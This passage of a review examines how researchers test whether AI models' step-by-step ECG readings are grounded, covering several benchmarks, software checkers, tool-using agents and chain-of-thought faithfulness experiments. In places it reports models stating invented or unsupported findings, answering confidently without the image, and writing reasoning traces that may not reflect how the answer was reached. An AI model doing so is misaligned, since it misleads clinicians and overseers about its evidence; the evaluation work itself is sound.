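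- Completion is the share of chains in which it answers every question correctly. One mistake ends the chain.
- Depth is the average number of questions, from 0 to 4, that it gets through for each finding before a mistake. After a mistake, the examiners insert the correct answers and move to the next finding. A model that locates the QRS complex but picks the wrong duration gets half a point for the third question, so it scores 2.5 for that finding.
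- Accuracy with supplied findings is how often it gives the right final decision after receiving all the correct earlier answers.

Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose Google model, judges whether each reply means the same as the correct answer. This is much easier than grading a free-form reading because the correct answer is already fixed. However, Gemini-3-Flash is also one of the models under test.

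### How reliable the measured answers are

The software finds the waves with a neural network that marks where each one starts and ends, then applies rules to correct the network's output. One rule accepts a wave only if it appears at the same time in at least four of the twelve leads. Oh and colleagues tested the software on recordings in which experts had marked the waves by hand. It found every QRS complex and about 98% of the P waves. About 6% of the P wave boundaries it marked had no match in the experts' markings, though some of these belonged to real P waves that the experts had left unmarked.

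In that test, a boundary counted as correct if it fell within 150 ms of the expert's. This tolerance is nearly four small squares on ECG paper, longer than a normal QRS complex. The test therefore shows that the software finds the waves, but not that it can distinguish a PR interval of 190 ms from one of 210 ms.

The physicians who took the examination provide a better check because they worked from the ECG images without seeing the software's output. They chose the same answer as the software on 93% to 100% of the measurement questions, so a doctor looking at the tracing would also reach most of the measured answers.

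### Right diagnoses with wrong steps

On PTB-XL, ECG-R1 got 85.86% of the initial diagnoses right but completed only 6.42% of the chains. The best model completed about 7%, or 11% under a more lenient count. Random guessing completed 0.24%.

A low completion rate could mean that the questions are unreasonable, so Oh and colleagues gave a sample of cases to a general practitioner (Physician A) and a board-certified specialist in internal medicine (Physician B). The sample had one case for each possible route through the questions, including 73 cases from PTB-XL.

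| Reader | Initial accuracy (%) | Completion (%) | Depth (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79.45 | 2.74 | 1.15 |
| ECG-R1 | 84.93 | 8.22 | 1.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.12 | 6.85 | 1.86 |
| Physician A | 86.30 | 56.16 | 3.47 |
| Physician B | 86.30 | 71.23 | 3.73 |

ECG-R1 was almost as good as the physicians at naming the diagnosis, but it completed only six of the 73 chains, while the physicians completed 41 and 52. Even with a sample this small, chance can't explain a gap that large. The physicians' completion rates on the MIMIC cases were similar, at 51% and 76%.

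The scores for each type of question show where the models fail.

| Question (PTB-XL sample, % correct) | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini-3-Flash | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Is it present | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Which lead | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Which stretch of tracing | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
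| How large | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Is the diagnosis settled | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash nearly always chose the right criterion to check, but it correctly judged whether the finding was present only 61% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. ECG-R1 picked the right section of the tracing about a quarter of the time. The physicians found locating and measuring the waves almost trivial. They most often erred in judging whether a finding was present and whether the evidence was sufficient.

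The models' trouble with locating and measuring doesn't come from the multiple-choice format. In a separate run, three models had to give the location and the measurement in their own words. A location counted as correct if its overlap with the correct one was at least half of the total span the two covered together. Completion fell only slightly, from 6.42% to 5.84% for ECG-R1.

Two members of the team had earlier worked on *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a similar examination for chest X-rays. To diagnose an enlarged heart, for example, a model has to choose the criterion (a heart more than half as wide as the chest), pick out the heart and chest in marked images, calculate the ratio and decide. The best of ten models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, completed 17% of these chains of steps. Models often chose the right criterion but then failed to identify the anatomy. When Lee and colleagues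 gave Gemini-2.5-Pro labelled landmarks and explained the calculation, it completed 56%. They then retested it without that help on new cases drawn from those it had failed or declined before, and it completed none.

### What training on the protocol changed

Jin and colleagues built ECG-R1 from Qwen3-VL-8B, and Oh and colleagues tested both models, so the examination also gives a before-and-after comparison. These PTB-XL figures are from the paper's first version, published in March 2026. In the October version, ECG-R1's scores are about half a point higher.

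| Model | Initial accuracy (%) | Completion (%) | Depth (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.85 | 5.67 | 1.53 |
| ECG-R1, after imitation | 85.12 | 5.45 | 1.80 |
| ECG-R1, after reinforcement learning | 85.41 | 5.90 | 1.79 |
| GEM | 84.37 | 6.13 | 1.34 |
| PULSE | 80.93 | 5.45 | 1.24 |

Training raised ECG-R1's initial accuracy in recognising diagnoses by about 32 points, from little better than guessing to near the physicians' level. But its completion of the chain of evidence for those diagnoses changed by less than a point, a difference that can easily be due to chance with about 3,000 cases.

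The protocol had some effect. ECG-R1 got further into each finding than GEM, which was trained on explanations without a fixed order. Much of that advantage came from choosing the right criterion to check, which ECG-R1 did 85% of the time and GEM 60%. ECG-R1 was better than GEM at locating waves on the MIMIC sample (38% to 27%), but not on the PTB-XL sample. These results are roughly what one would expect from ECG-R1's training text, which stated the criteria explicitly but was written without access to the images.

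Reinforcement learning did not change depth, so rewarding key phrases apparently did not make the model better at finding the evidence in a tracing.

### How errors compound

Completion is a harsh measure because a single mistake fails the whole chain. If a reader answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of completing a chain of *t* questions is *p*ᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show how small differences in single-step accuracy become large differences on long tasks.

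Oh and colleagues describe an average chain as about eight turns. Over eight turns, 95% accuracy gives a completion rate of 0.95⁸ = 0.66, while 70% accuracy gives 0.7⁸ = 0.06. Working backwards, the physicians' completion rates on PTB-XL correspond to about 93% and 96% accuracy per question, and the best models' to about 71%. So the models complete roughly a tenth as many chains as the physicians because they are about 25 points less accurate on each question. (A table in the October version puts the average nearer eleven turns. Over eleven, the same accuracies would give 0.57 and 0.02.)

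The average hides large differences between diagnoses. Multiplying the scores in the table above gives a rough estimate for left bundle branch block. For the first finding, the wide QRS complex, Gemini-3-Flash would get through all the questions about 8% of the time:

0.962 × 0.610 × 0.533 × 0.364 × 0.670 = 0.076

Its chance of completing all 19 questions would be about one in 3,000. Even Physician B would complete the chain only a little more than half the time. Most of the chains that models complete must therefore be short.

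The same arithmetic means that completion could improve quickly. A model that reached 92% accuracy per question would complete half of its eight-question chains.

However, errors aren't really independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task that needs no medical images or difficult knowledge. Most were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in their main test was getting fewer than half of the totals right. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones. Models that reason before each answer did not show this effect.

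The ECG examination prevents a model's early mistakes from affecting its later answers. The completion measure stops at the first mistake, and the depth measure replaces a wrong answer with the correct one before continuing. When a model writes its own reading, an early mistake can carry into later steps, so the examination may somewhat overstate how well the model would read step by step in use.

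### Removing or replacing the ECG

To find out how much the models used the recordings, Oh and colleagues repeated the examination once without the ECG and once with an ECG from a case with a different diagnosis. They kept the questions and correct answers the same.

| Model and input (PTB-XL) | Initial accuracy (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1, correct ECG | 85.86 | 6.42 |
| ECG-R1, no ECG | 50.06 | 0.39 |
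| ECG-R1, wrong ECG | 54.15 | 3.44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, correct ECG | 63.72 | 6.84 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no ECG | 55.12 | 2.50 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, wrong ECG | 55.54 | 5.35 |

Without an ECG, initial accuracy fell to about chance. GEM's fell to 55.35% on PTB-XL and 50.73% on MIMIC, exactly what a model would score by answering "no" every time. So the specialised models' initial diagnoses depend on the tracing.

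Models can answer some medical test questions without seeing the image. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, replaced the images in 60 questions from Italy's state medical examination, some of them about ECGs, with a blank white picture. The model consistently answered 38 of the questions correctly with or without the image, presumably because the written case description was enough. On 35 questions it noted that the image was missing, but it confidently answered 29 of those anyway, although its instructions allowed it to decline. ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark asks only about the recording, so the models tested on it had no case description to rely on.

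With no ECG or the wrong one, the models' progress through the steps (depth) fell much less than their initial accuracy, staying at 72% to 91% of its usual level. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG for an overall diagnostic impression, but that the correct image helps them little once a question requires a particular wave or measurement.

The depth figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A model can answer the first question about each finding without the ECG, because that question is about choosing a criterion, and it can often guess the answer to the second. Gemini-3-Flash's depth is normally about 2.1, and nearly a full point of that comes from choosing criteria. Without the ECG, its depth was 1.88, so most of the part that could depend on the ECG remained, but that part was small to begin with.

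Gemini-3-Flash completed 6.84% of the chains with the right ECG and only slightly fewer, 5.35%, with another patient's. Some of the completions with the wrong ECG are probably coincidence, since an unrelated ECG will often match the right one on a finding such as a normal QRS complex. But random answering, at 0.24%, is too low a baseline, because a model that knows the criteria can complete several per cent of the chains without information about the patient. The correct recording made more difference to ECG-R1, which completed nearly twice as many chains with it as with the wrong one.

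Wrong answers about location also don't prove that a diagnosis came from a superficial impression. The encoder might pick up the width of the QRS complex and pass on enough information to identify a bundle branch block, but not in a form that the language model can turn into milliseconds or a position on the tracing. The diagnosis would then depend on the right feature even though the model couldn't report it, just as people can recognise a face without being able to say how far apart the eyes are. The measurements in the text would still be unreliable, so a clinician who wants to check the written steps would face the same practical problem.

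### Supplying the correct findings

If the models' main weakness is finding evidence in the tracing, supplying that evidence should fix most of their errors, and it did for general-purpose and broad medical models. Hulu-Med-32B scored 57% on the initial question and 99% when given the correct answers to all the earlier steps. Its inference was sound once the grounding was provided.

The ECG-specialised models got worse, with ECG-R1 falling from 86% to 23% on PTB-XL and GEM from 84% to 67%. In March, Oh and colleagues took this as evidence that these models connect overall signal patterns directly to diagnoses and have not learned to reason from findings.

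But ECG-R1's score of 23% is lower than the 34% that random answering gets on this three-option question. A model that ignored the findings should have done no worse than chance, and one that repeated its initial diagnosis would have scored about 86%. The low score suggests that ECG-R1 kept choosing a wrong option, most likely "further findings are required", which is always wrong at the last step. The instructions given to every model may have encouraged this, since they include acknowledging when further findings are needed.

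The October version includes an experiment that largely confirms this explanation. It supplied the findings one at a time and allowed only "yes" or "no" after each. With all the findings, ECG-R1 was right about 90% of the time. It still sometimes replied that it needed more findings, which counted as an error. When it had between half and three quarters of the findings, it did this in up to 12% of its answers on PTB-XL and 18% on MIMIC. Oh and colleagues call these replies a failure to follow instructions and warn against attributing the whole difference to any one feature of the wording.

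Physician A's results also suggest that the final question is awkward. On the PTB-XL sample, this doctor got 86% of the initial diagnoses right but only 73% of the final decisions after receiving the correct findings. This drop doesn't show that the doctor can't reason from findings.

So the fall to 23% is partly a format failure, but the 90% score isn't evidence that ECG-R1 uses the findings. It was already right 86% of the time without them, so it could have scored nearly as high by repeating its initial answers. Hulu-Med-32B's gain is more informative because its initial accuracy was close to chance.

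Supplying written findings with the wrong ECG better indicates which of the two a model relies on. The findings are correct in every column of this table, and only the recording changes.

| Final decisions correct, findings supplied (PTB-XL, %) | Correct ECG | No ECG | Wrong ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.96 | 93.29 | 91.60 |
| GEM | 67.28 | 30.51 | 31.26 |
| ECG-R1 | 22.60 | 15.82 | 17.06 |

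Gemini-3-Flash did equally well in all three conditions, so it must have based its decisions on the text. GEM's accuracy fell by more than half when the recording changed but the correct findings stayed the same. Its decisions evidently depended heavily on the recording, even when the written steps were enough to determine the diagnosis. The problem with the answer options makes ECG-R1's figures hard to interpret. A yes-or-no version with the wrong ECG would be a much better test of whether it relies on the findings or the tracing.

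These results show that two models can treat the same written evidence very differently, and that a model trained to explain its ECG readings may give that evidence less weight than a general-purpose model does. The results don't directly measure faithfulness, because the models received the steps instead of writing them.

### Limits of the examination

Oh and colleagues dropped recordings whose stored label disagreed with their software. They also removed borderline recordings by manual review, so the examination can't test whether a model recognises uncertainty. They balanced the cases across the different routes to each diagnosis, which gives unusual presentations more weight than they have in a hospital. Some diagnoses are still scarce, with PTB-XL supplying only three positive cases of second-degree block and nine of third-degree block.

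The 17 diagnoses cover blocks, thickened ventricles, early beats, infarction and ischaemia. They don't include atrial fibrillation, electrolyte disorders or a prolonged QT interval, and no case asks about technical quality. Much of the first and fifth groups of checks in ECG-R1's protocol is therefore untested here.

The examination also requires every criterion in order, although a cardiologist may reasonably make a diagnosis from one unmistakable finding without looking for the others. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a version that lets a reader stop early when the evidence is strong. The strictness lowers completion rates for both physicians and models, so it can't account for much of the gap between them.

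The newest general-purpose models in the published results date from December 2025, and later ones may do better. But there is little sign of a large improvement in the first half of 2026. The best of the seven models that Li and colleagues tested on hospital ECGs scored only 20.15 out of 100, though with a different scoring method.

The examination's most important limit for judging step-by-step readings is that models answer preset questions instead of writing their own readings. ECG-R1 normally writes a six-part reading in one pass and selects which measurements to mention. It might avoid claims it can't support, or give a correct PR interval in its usual phrasing but still fail a multiple-choice question about where that interval lies. Xu and colleagues instead checked the statements that models wrote in their own traces. The advantage of an examination is that a model can't do well by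 writing only about the easy parts of a recording.

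## Checking written readings against the signal with software

Xu and colleagues check models' own readings with software called ECG_ReasonEval. It takes a reasoning trace and the recording it describes, and gives the trace two scores. The perception score measures how many of the stated findings are in the signal. The deduction score measures whether the findings, with the diagnosis removed, point to the right disease.

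### From a sentence to a test

The perception score is produced by an agent, a language model that can write and run code. Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5. The agent receives the reasoning trace, the recorded voltages (5,000 per lead) and the output of a segmentation tool, a separate neural network that marks where each wave starts and ends. It lists the findings in the trace, then writes a short program that returns true or false for each one. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and repairs the code.

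The paper's printed example tests for a heart rate above 100 by comparing the average rate in lead II with that limit. "The RR intervals are irregular" takes more work, because the program has to turn "irregular" into a number. One way is to divide the standard deviation of the intervals (roughly, their typical distance from the average) by the average:

variability = standard deviation of RR intervals ÷ average RR interval

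Suppose the segmentation tool finds twelve intervals of 600, 900, 500, 800, 700, 1,000, 600, 900, 750, 650, 850 and 750 ms. Their average is 750 ms and their standard deviation is 141 ms, so the variability is 0.19. With a limit of 0.10, the program confirms the finding. In a steady rhythm with intervals between 740 and 760 ms, the variability would be about 0.01 and the program would reject it.

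The agent chooses the limit when it writes the code, so its verdict on a borderline rhythm depends partly on that choice. The exact wording of the claim also matters. "Irregularly irregular" means that the beats follow no pattern. Intervals that alternate between 500 and 1,000 ms have a variability of 0.33 but follow a predictable pattern, so a program that computed only the variability would wrongly confirm that the rhythm is irregularly irregular.

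Segmentation errors can distort the result more. If a heart beats steadily every 750 ms and the tool misses one beat in the middle of the recording, two intervals merge into one of 1,500 ms. The variability rises to 0.26, higher than in the truly irregular example above.

### How often the checker is right

To test the agent, Xu and colleagues had it check 1,000 stored notes from MIMIC-IV-ECG, using a tenth of them for tuning and the rest for the results. They assumed that the notes were mostly right, so a good checker should confirm them. It confirmed 83% of the individual findings, and it confirmed every finding in 67% of the notes. (One of the printed notes compares the rhythm with an earlier one and considers digitalis, a heart drug, as a cause of the changes. That reads like a cardiologist's work, not a machine's.)

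They then reversed descriptions in the notes, changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression". The agent confirmed every finding in only 12% of these altered notes.

That 12% probably understates how often the agent accepts a single false finding, because one rejection is enough to fail a note. The 83% and 67% figures imply about two findings per note, since 0.83² is 0.69. If both findings were reversed, an agent that wrongly accepted each one 35% of the time would pass only 12% of the notes. If only one was reversed, an agent that passed 12% of the notes would be accepting the false finding about 15% of the time. Reversed findings are also fairly easy to reject. The test doesn't include subtler mistakes, such as a trace that gives a PR interval of 160 ms when the true value is 190 ms.

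The team's physicians reviewed the failures among the tuning notes and attributed 63% to the segmentation tool and 17% to wrong notes. If about a third of the 100 tuning notes failed, as in the main test, that 17% is only five or six notes. Some of these were clear mistakes, such as a "short P-R interval" that a reviewer found normal. Others were closer to matters of opinion, such as minor ST and T wave abnormalities that the reviewer put down to artefact or a normal variant.

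The checker needs both the neural segmentation tool and a capable model to write its code. Without the tool, the share of fully confirmed notes fell to 58%. When Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, wrote the code, the share fell to 24%.

### Do the findings point to the right disease?

For the deduction score, Xu and colleagues collected diagnostic criteria from four medical reference websites, including Wikipedia. The software removes the diagnosis from a reasoning trace, converts the remaining text into a vector and retrieves the criteria with the most similar vectors. The trace scores well if those criteria belong to the disease on the recording's stored label. When three physicians wrote their own criteria for each disease, the closest match belonged to the correct disease about 80% of the time.

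This score compares the retrieved criteria with the stored label, not with the model's own conclusion. It therefore comes closer to measuring whether the text resembles a description of the right disease than whether the inference is sound. Suppose a model misses the P waves in a patient with sinus arrhythmia, reports an irregular rhythm without P waves and concludes atrial fibrillation. Its inference is sound, but it scores zero because the label is different. A model that invents deep Q waves for a patient who has had an infarction gets full marks.

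The search can also return the wrong match when entries resemble each other. One physician defined an incomplete right bundle branch block in two short phrases, and the two closest matches were for an incomplete *left* bundle branch block. They scored less than 0.001 higher than the correct answer on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

### What the models' traces scored

Xu and colleagues tested models on four tasks. One used 800 MIMIC recordings with eight possible diagnoses. The other three used multiple-choice questions from ECG-QA, a public collection of ECG questions, and covered diagnoses, rhythm and wave shape (or "form"). The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the four tasks.

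| Model | Input | Every finding confirmed (%) | Individual findings confirmed (%) | Closest criteria match the label (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | Signal | 7–30 | 52–62 | 4–20 | 1–15 |
| QoQ-Med | Signal | 0–25 | 46–69 | 9–21 | 8–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Plot | 3–6 | 52–59 | 18–25 | 20–22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plot | 15–16 | 63–67 | 28–47 | 28–39 |

The two highest perception scores came from models that take the signal directly. QoQ-Med, a medical model that also accepts images and patient records, had every finding confirmed in 25% of its rhythm traces, and OpenTSLM reached 30% on wave shape. But each model scored this high on only one task. QoQ-Med scored 3% on wave shape and 0% on the ECG-QA diagnoses, while Gemini was much steadier at 15–16%. The results therefore don't show that signal-based models are generally better at perception.

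All of these are far below the 67% for the stored notes, which Xu and colleagues use as an estimate of physician performance. Part of the gap probably comes from length. If 65% of a model's findings are confirmed and it writes four per trace, all four will be confirmed about 18% of the time (0.65⁴), close to Gemini's result. Even at the notes' rate of 83% per finding, all four would be confirmed only 47% of the time. A six-part protocol reading contains many more statements, so it would nearly always fail by this measure. The share of individual findings confirmed is a fairer comparison, and Gemini trails the notes by 16 to 20 percentage points on it.

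Final accuracy correlated strongly with the deduction score (0.70, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and weakly with the perception score (0.18). Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can classify well without reading the signal correctly. These correlations aren't strong evidence for that conclusion, though it may be true. Final accuracy and the deduction score both depend on the same stored label, so they should correlate. If each data point is one model on one task, there are at most 20 points, so a correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true value of zero or of about 0.5.

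The perception score also weights all findings equally, so a correct "heart rate 75" counts as much as a correct "ST elevation in V1", although only the second might decide the diagnosis. A model can raise its score by adding safe statements about normal findings, which would weaken any link between the score and accuracy.

### Did Claude choose the diagnosis first?

Xu and colleagues also cite these scores as evidence that Claude invents findings to fit a diagnosis. They describe Claude as good at deduction but poor at perception, and OpenTSLM as good at perception but lacking medical knowledge. However, the two models differ little in perception when findings are checked individually, with 52–59% of Claude's confirmed and 52–62% of OpenTSLM's. Claude's final answers were also wrong about four times in five, so it usually did not have a correct diagnosis to fit findings to.

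A model could produce false findings in three ways. It could be justifying a diagnosis it has already chosen, or reasoning from a misread wave. The image vectors might also vaguely suggest "infarction", which would make the model more likely to report both the diagnosis and the Q waves without either one causing the other.

These explanations predict different patterns of error. If a model reasons from its misreadings, a false finding should usually lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the model reaches the diagnosis before the findings or separately from them, the findings can be wrong without affecting accuracy. The weak correlation with perception fits the second pattern, but a noisy checker could also produce it. A more informative test would compare accuracy when the software confirmed the decisive finding in a trace with accuracy when it didn't.

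The order of the text in a protocol reading doesn't indicate what determined the diagnosis, although it was a clue in Claude's infarction trace. ECG-R1 puts the diagnosis last because its training text did.

### Marking the waves before the model reads them

Software can also measure the signal before the model writes anything. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* with LuminaECG, a two-billion-parameter model. A program finds the waves in all twelve leads and colours them on the ECG image, with P waves in green, QRS complexes in red and T waves in blue. The model then writes an eight-part report in Chinese, covering rhythm, intervals, axis and voltage, conduction, ST and T changes, signal quality, evidence and conclusion. The evidence part must link the conclusion to a measurement or a coloured wave.

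The colours let a clinician see on the image if the program has put the end of a QRS complex in the wrong place, whereas nobody can see where ECG-R1 locates the end of a wave.

The table gives average errors on about 80,000 held-out MIMIC recordings.

| Model | Heart rate (beats/min) | PR interval (ms) | QRS duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LuminaECG | 0.43 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.45 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
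| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.37 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.87 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| LuminaECG's base model, untrained on ECGs | 19.58 | 24.9 | 26.6 |
| ECG-R1 | 38.00 | 48.4 | 24.8 |

In the PR column, the three large general-purpose models do no better than the small untrained one, and the printed examples suggest why. For both patients shown, GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and the largest Qwen3-VL model all gave a PR interval of about 160 ms. One patient's PR interval was 204 ms, and the other had atrial fibrillation, so there were no P waves to measure from. The models seem to have given a typical value instead of an estimate. Always answering 160 ms would probably give an average error much like theirs.

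LuminaECG's reported errors are impressively small, but they show only how closely it reproduces a program's measurements. The same kind of software pipeline produced the numbers in its training reports, the coloured boundaries on its images and the reference values for the test. If the program misplaces a P wave, LuminaECG can repeat the mistake and still be scored as correct. Gao and colleagues also didn't train a version without the coloured boundaries, so it's unclear how much they help.

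Numbers are also only part of the report. GPT-4o wrote the training reports from the machine's diagnosis and the measurements, without seeing the ECG. Gao and colleagues told it to leave out any detail the diagnosis didn't determine, which is stricter than the instructions behind ECG-R1. But GPT-4o could still describe wave shapes that the diagnosis implied, such as Q waves in the leads associated with a given infarction. When LuminaECG writes that the red QRS in V1 has an rSR′ shape, the colour makes this look like an observation, but the model, like ECG-R1, may be repeating wording associated with the diagnosis.

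Accurate intervals don't guarantee correct diagnoses either. In one printed case, LuminaECG gave a PR interval of 195 ms where the reference report gave 204 ms. The difference is less than a quarter of a small square, but it crosses the 200 ms limit for first-degree block. The reference report didn't diagnose a block either, even though its figure was above the limit. On PTB-XL, LuminaECG's F1 was 0.89 for atrial fibrillation but only 0.43 for first-degree block, the diagnosis that follows most directly from one measurement. Gao and colleagues don't report LuminaECG's PR errors on that dataset, so the cause could be worse measurement, different labelling habits or a failure to apply the limit.

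LuminaECG found 51% of the urgent or otherwise critical abnormalities in PTB-XL, while none of the general-purpose models found more than 10%. ECG-R1 found 1% in a similar test on MIMIC. Since ECG-R1 got about 86% of the initial diagnoses right in ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark, the 1% is more likely due to a problem with the prompt or with extracting its answers. Such a problem may also explain its heart rate error of 38.

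### Leaving the measuring to a program

A simpler approach is to let the language model call a measuring program and report the result. *ECG-Agent* (Chung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained text-only language models to do this. When a user asks about an interval, the model calls NeuroKit2, a public signal-processing package, and turns the output into a sentence. For diagnoses, it calls a separate classifier.

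Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. For twelve-lead ECGs, the four ECG-Agent models scored between 3.44 and 3.54, compared with 2.48 for GEM and 2.27 for PULSE. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Chung and colleagues took the correct measurements from a different program, Uni-G, so their models couldn't score well just by repeating NeuroKit2's mistakes. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, did almost as well as the largest, with 32 billion, which makes sense if accuracy depends mostly on the tools.

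The text can be wrong even when the right number is available. In the twelve-lead tests, the models' replies matched the tool output only 85% to 89% of the time. Ordinary software should be able to prevent such errors by inserting the measured value into the sentence.

ECG-Agent's design also separates the explanation from the diagnosis, because its classifier works from the signal and not from NeuroKit2's intervals. A reply could correctly give a PR interval of 220 ms and a diagnosis of first-degree block even though the measurement played no part in the diagnosis.

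*Cardiologent* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) connects the two more closely. (This is a different Oh from the one behind ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark.) The system monitors rhythm from lead II and a pulse sensor. Programs measure the rate, the regularity of the beats, the P wave and the QRS complex, and several copies of a language model use those measurements to debate the rhythm. Every number in the reading comes from a program, but a fine-tuned language model still proposes the rhythm from the waveform, and the outcome of the debate doesn't have to follow from the numbers.

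In a small demonstration, *Editable XAI* (2026) divides ECG interpretation into nine steps from a textbook and trains a separate small network for each one, using NeuroKit2 measurements as input and a decision rule as a guide. Later steps also take the results of earlier ones as input, so changing an early result can change the diagnosis. But the system can use only findings that someone has defined as measurements.

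Showing the arithmetic is a weaker safeguard. Velingker and colleagues report that the instructions for CAMEL's training conversations required individual measurements and the calculation before each final value. A reader can then check the average of the listed intervals. In use, however, CAMEL generates the list itself, so the average may be calculated correctly from invented intervals.

Other systems check the report after drafting it. *ATRIA* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a demonstration by the Korean company MedicalAI, stores every measurement and classifier output, and a reviewing model flags statements that these don't support. In one example, it flagged the sentence "QTc 444 ms is in the borderline range", which went on to give limits of 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. It confirmed the 444 ms but found that the limits weren't in the stored data. The printed verdict doesn't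 mention the more obvious problem, that 444 is below both limits. Hong and colleagues give four such cases and no accuracy figures. The method compares the report with stored outputs, not the signal, so a wrong measurement would count as support.

### Which steps software can verify

In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) wrote 47 short diagnostic criteria and sorted them by whether a program could test them. Only 14 had a numerical check. Those 14 covered the QRS duration, PR interval, QTc, axis, voltage, heart rate, ST level in lead II and Q wave width. The other 33 included criteria on paper speed, the calibration pulse, lead reversal, potassium and the effects of digoxin.

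GPT-4.1-mini then wrote reports on 1,083 PTB-XL patients, with software supplying three criteria that seemed relevant to each. In 47% of the reports, it applied at least one criterion that had no check or that the measurements contradicted. Of these 647 criteria, 639 had no check. The study deliberately included a high share of untestable criteria, so the 47% isn't an estimate for ordinary reports. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, also applied 211 testable criteria that the measurements contradicted, and a second measuring program agreed in 203 of those cases.

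Software is quite good at catching false numerical claims, but a true one doesn't establish a diagnosis. Irankhah and colleagues removed every criterion that either program failed to support. Of the criteria left in GPT-4.1-mini's reports, only 27.5% had a matching finding in the cardiologists' stored codes. Some codes are probably missing, and a measurement can cross a limit without a cardiologist considering it worth recording.

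Applied to the steps of a reading protocol, the evidence suggests roughly this division:

| Check | What software can test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | Drift, noise, some swapped electrodes | Slightly misplaced electrodes; paper speed, if it has only the digital signal |
| Rate and rhythm | Rate, spacing of beats, most P waves | Whether a faint bump is a P wave or noise |
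| Conduction and axis | PR interval, QRS duration, axis | Values within a few milliseconds of a limit |
| Hypertrophy | Wave heights against voltage limits | Whether the muscle is actually thick |
| Ischaemia | ST level, Q wave size, direction of T waves | The cause of the change |
| Electrolytes and QT | QTc, height of T waves | The potassium level |

Claims about rate, intervals and voltages are the easiest to check because they are already numbers or have accepted limits. The result still depends on finding the waves correctly, and QTc is harder to check than QRS duration because the T wave often fades gradually into the baseline.

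Ischaemia is harder to check because inflammation of the sac around the heart (pericarditis), a bundle branch block or a harmless variant can also raise the ST segment. A program can confirm that the segment is 1 mm high in three neighbouring leads, but that height alone doesn't identify the cause. Clinicians distinguish the causes partly by the shape and spread of the changes, which software can describe to some extent, and partly by symptoms, blood tests and earlier ECGs, which the recording doesn't contain. Electrolyte disturbances are hard to check for similar reasons. Software can measure the height of the "tall, tented T waves" associated with high potassium, but the tented shape has no agreed numerical definition, and only a blood test can confirm the potassium level.

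These systems check technical quality the least. Xu and colleagues told their agent to ignore statements such as "Artifact is present", along with named diagnoses and anything about pacemakers. LuminaECG's signal-quality step includes filter settings such as "60 Hz notch", which someone looking at the waveform can't confirm. Selivanov and colleagues report that ECG-LLM, which reads the signal without a measuring tool, got only 43% of PTB-XL's noise questions exactly right.

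Programs can measure noise, so this gap is partly a matter of priorities. It also affects the other steps, because noise makes the segmentation tool more likely to miss a beat or misplace the edge of a wave. A checker that ignores the quality statement may then reject a true finding or confirm a false one later in the same trace.

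## Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

A measuring program can confirm that the QTc in a reasoning trace is correct, but not that the model used it. To find that out, someone has to change the number, keep the ECG the same and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Much medical research on reasoning traces assumes the result of such a test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from 2024 and 2025, 35 of them about medicine. In 14 of the 35, a central claim held only if the trace was a true account of how the model reached its answer.

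### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

The basic methods come from work on text-only models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It wrote a trace of about four sentences for each question, and the researchers then altered the trace in several ways:

- **Cutting it short.** They kept only the first sentence, or the first two, and so on, and asked for the answer at each point. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the trace made no difference to it.
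- **Inserting an error.** Another model rewrote one sentence with a mistake in it, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options didn't include 6%, so it chose 4.67%.
- **Rewording it.** Another model paraphrased the opening sentences without access to the question. A fall in accuracy would have suggested that the exact wording carried information that people can't read, but accuracy barely changed.

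They also replaced whole reasoning traces with rows of dots to see if the model simply benefited from having more tokens in which to compute. This didn't raise accuracy.

The table shows four of the eight sets. Each sensitivity score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut or corrupted the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Sensitivity to cutting (0–1) | Sensitivity to errors (0–1) |
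|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
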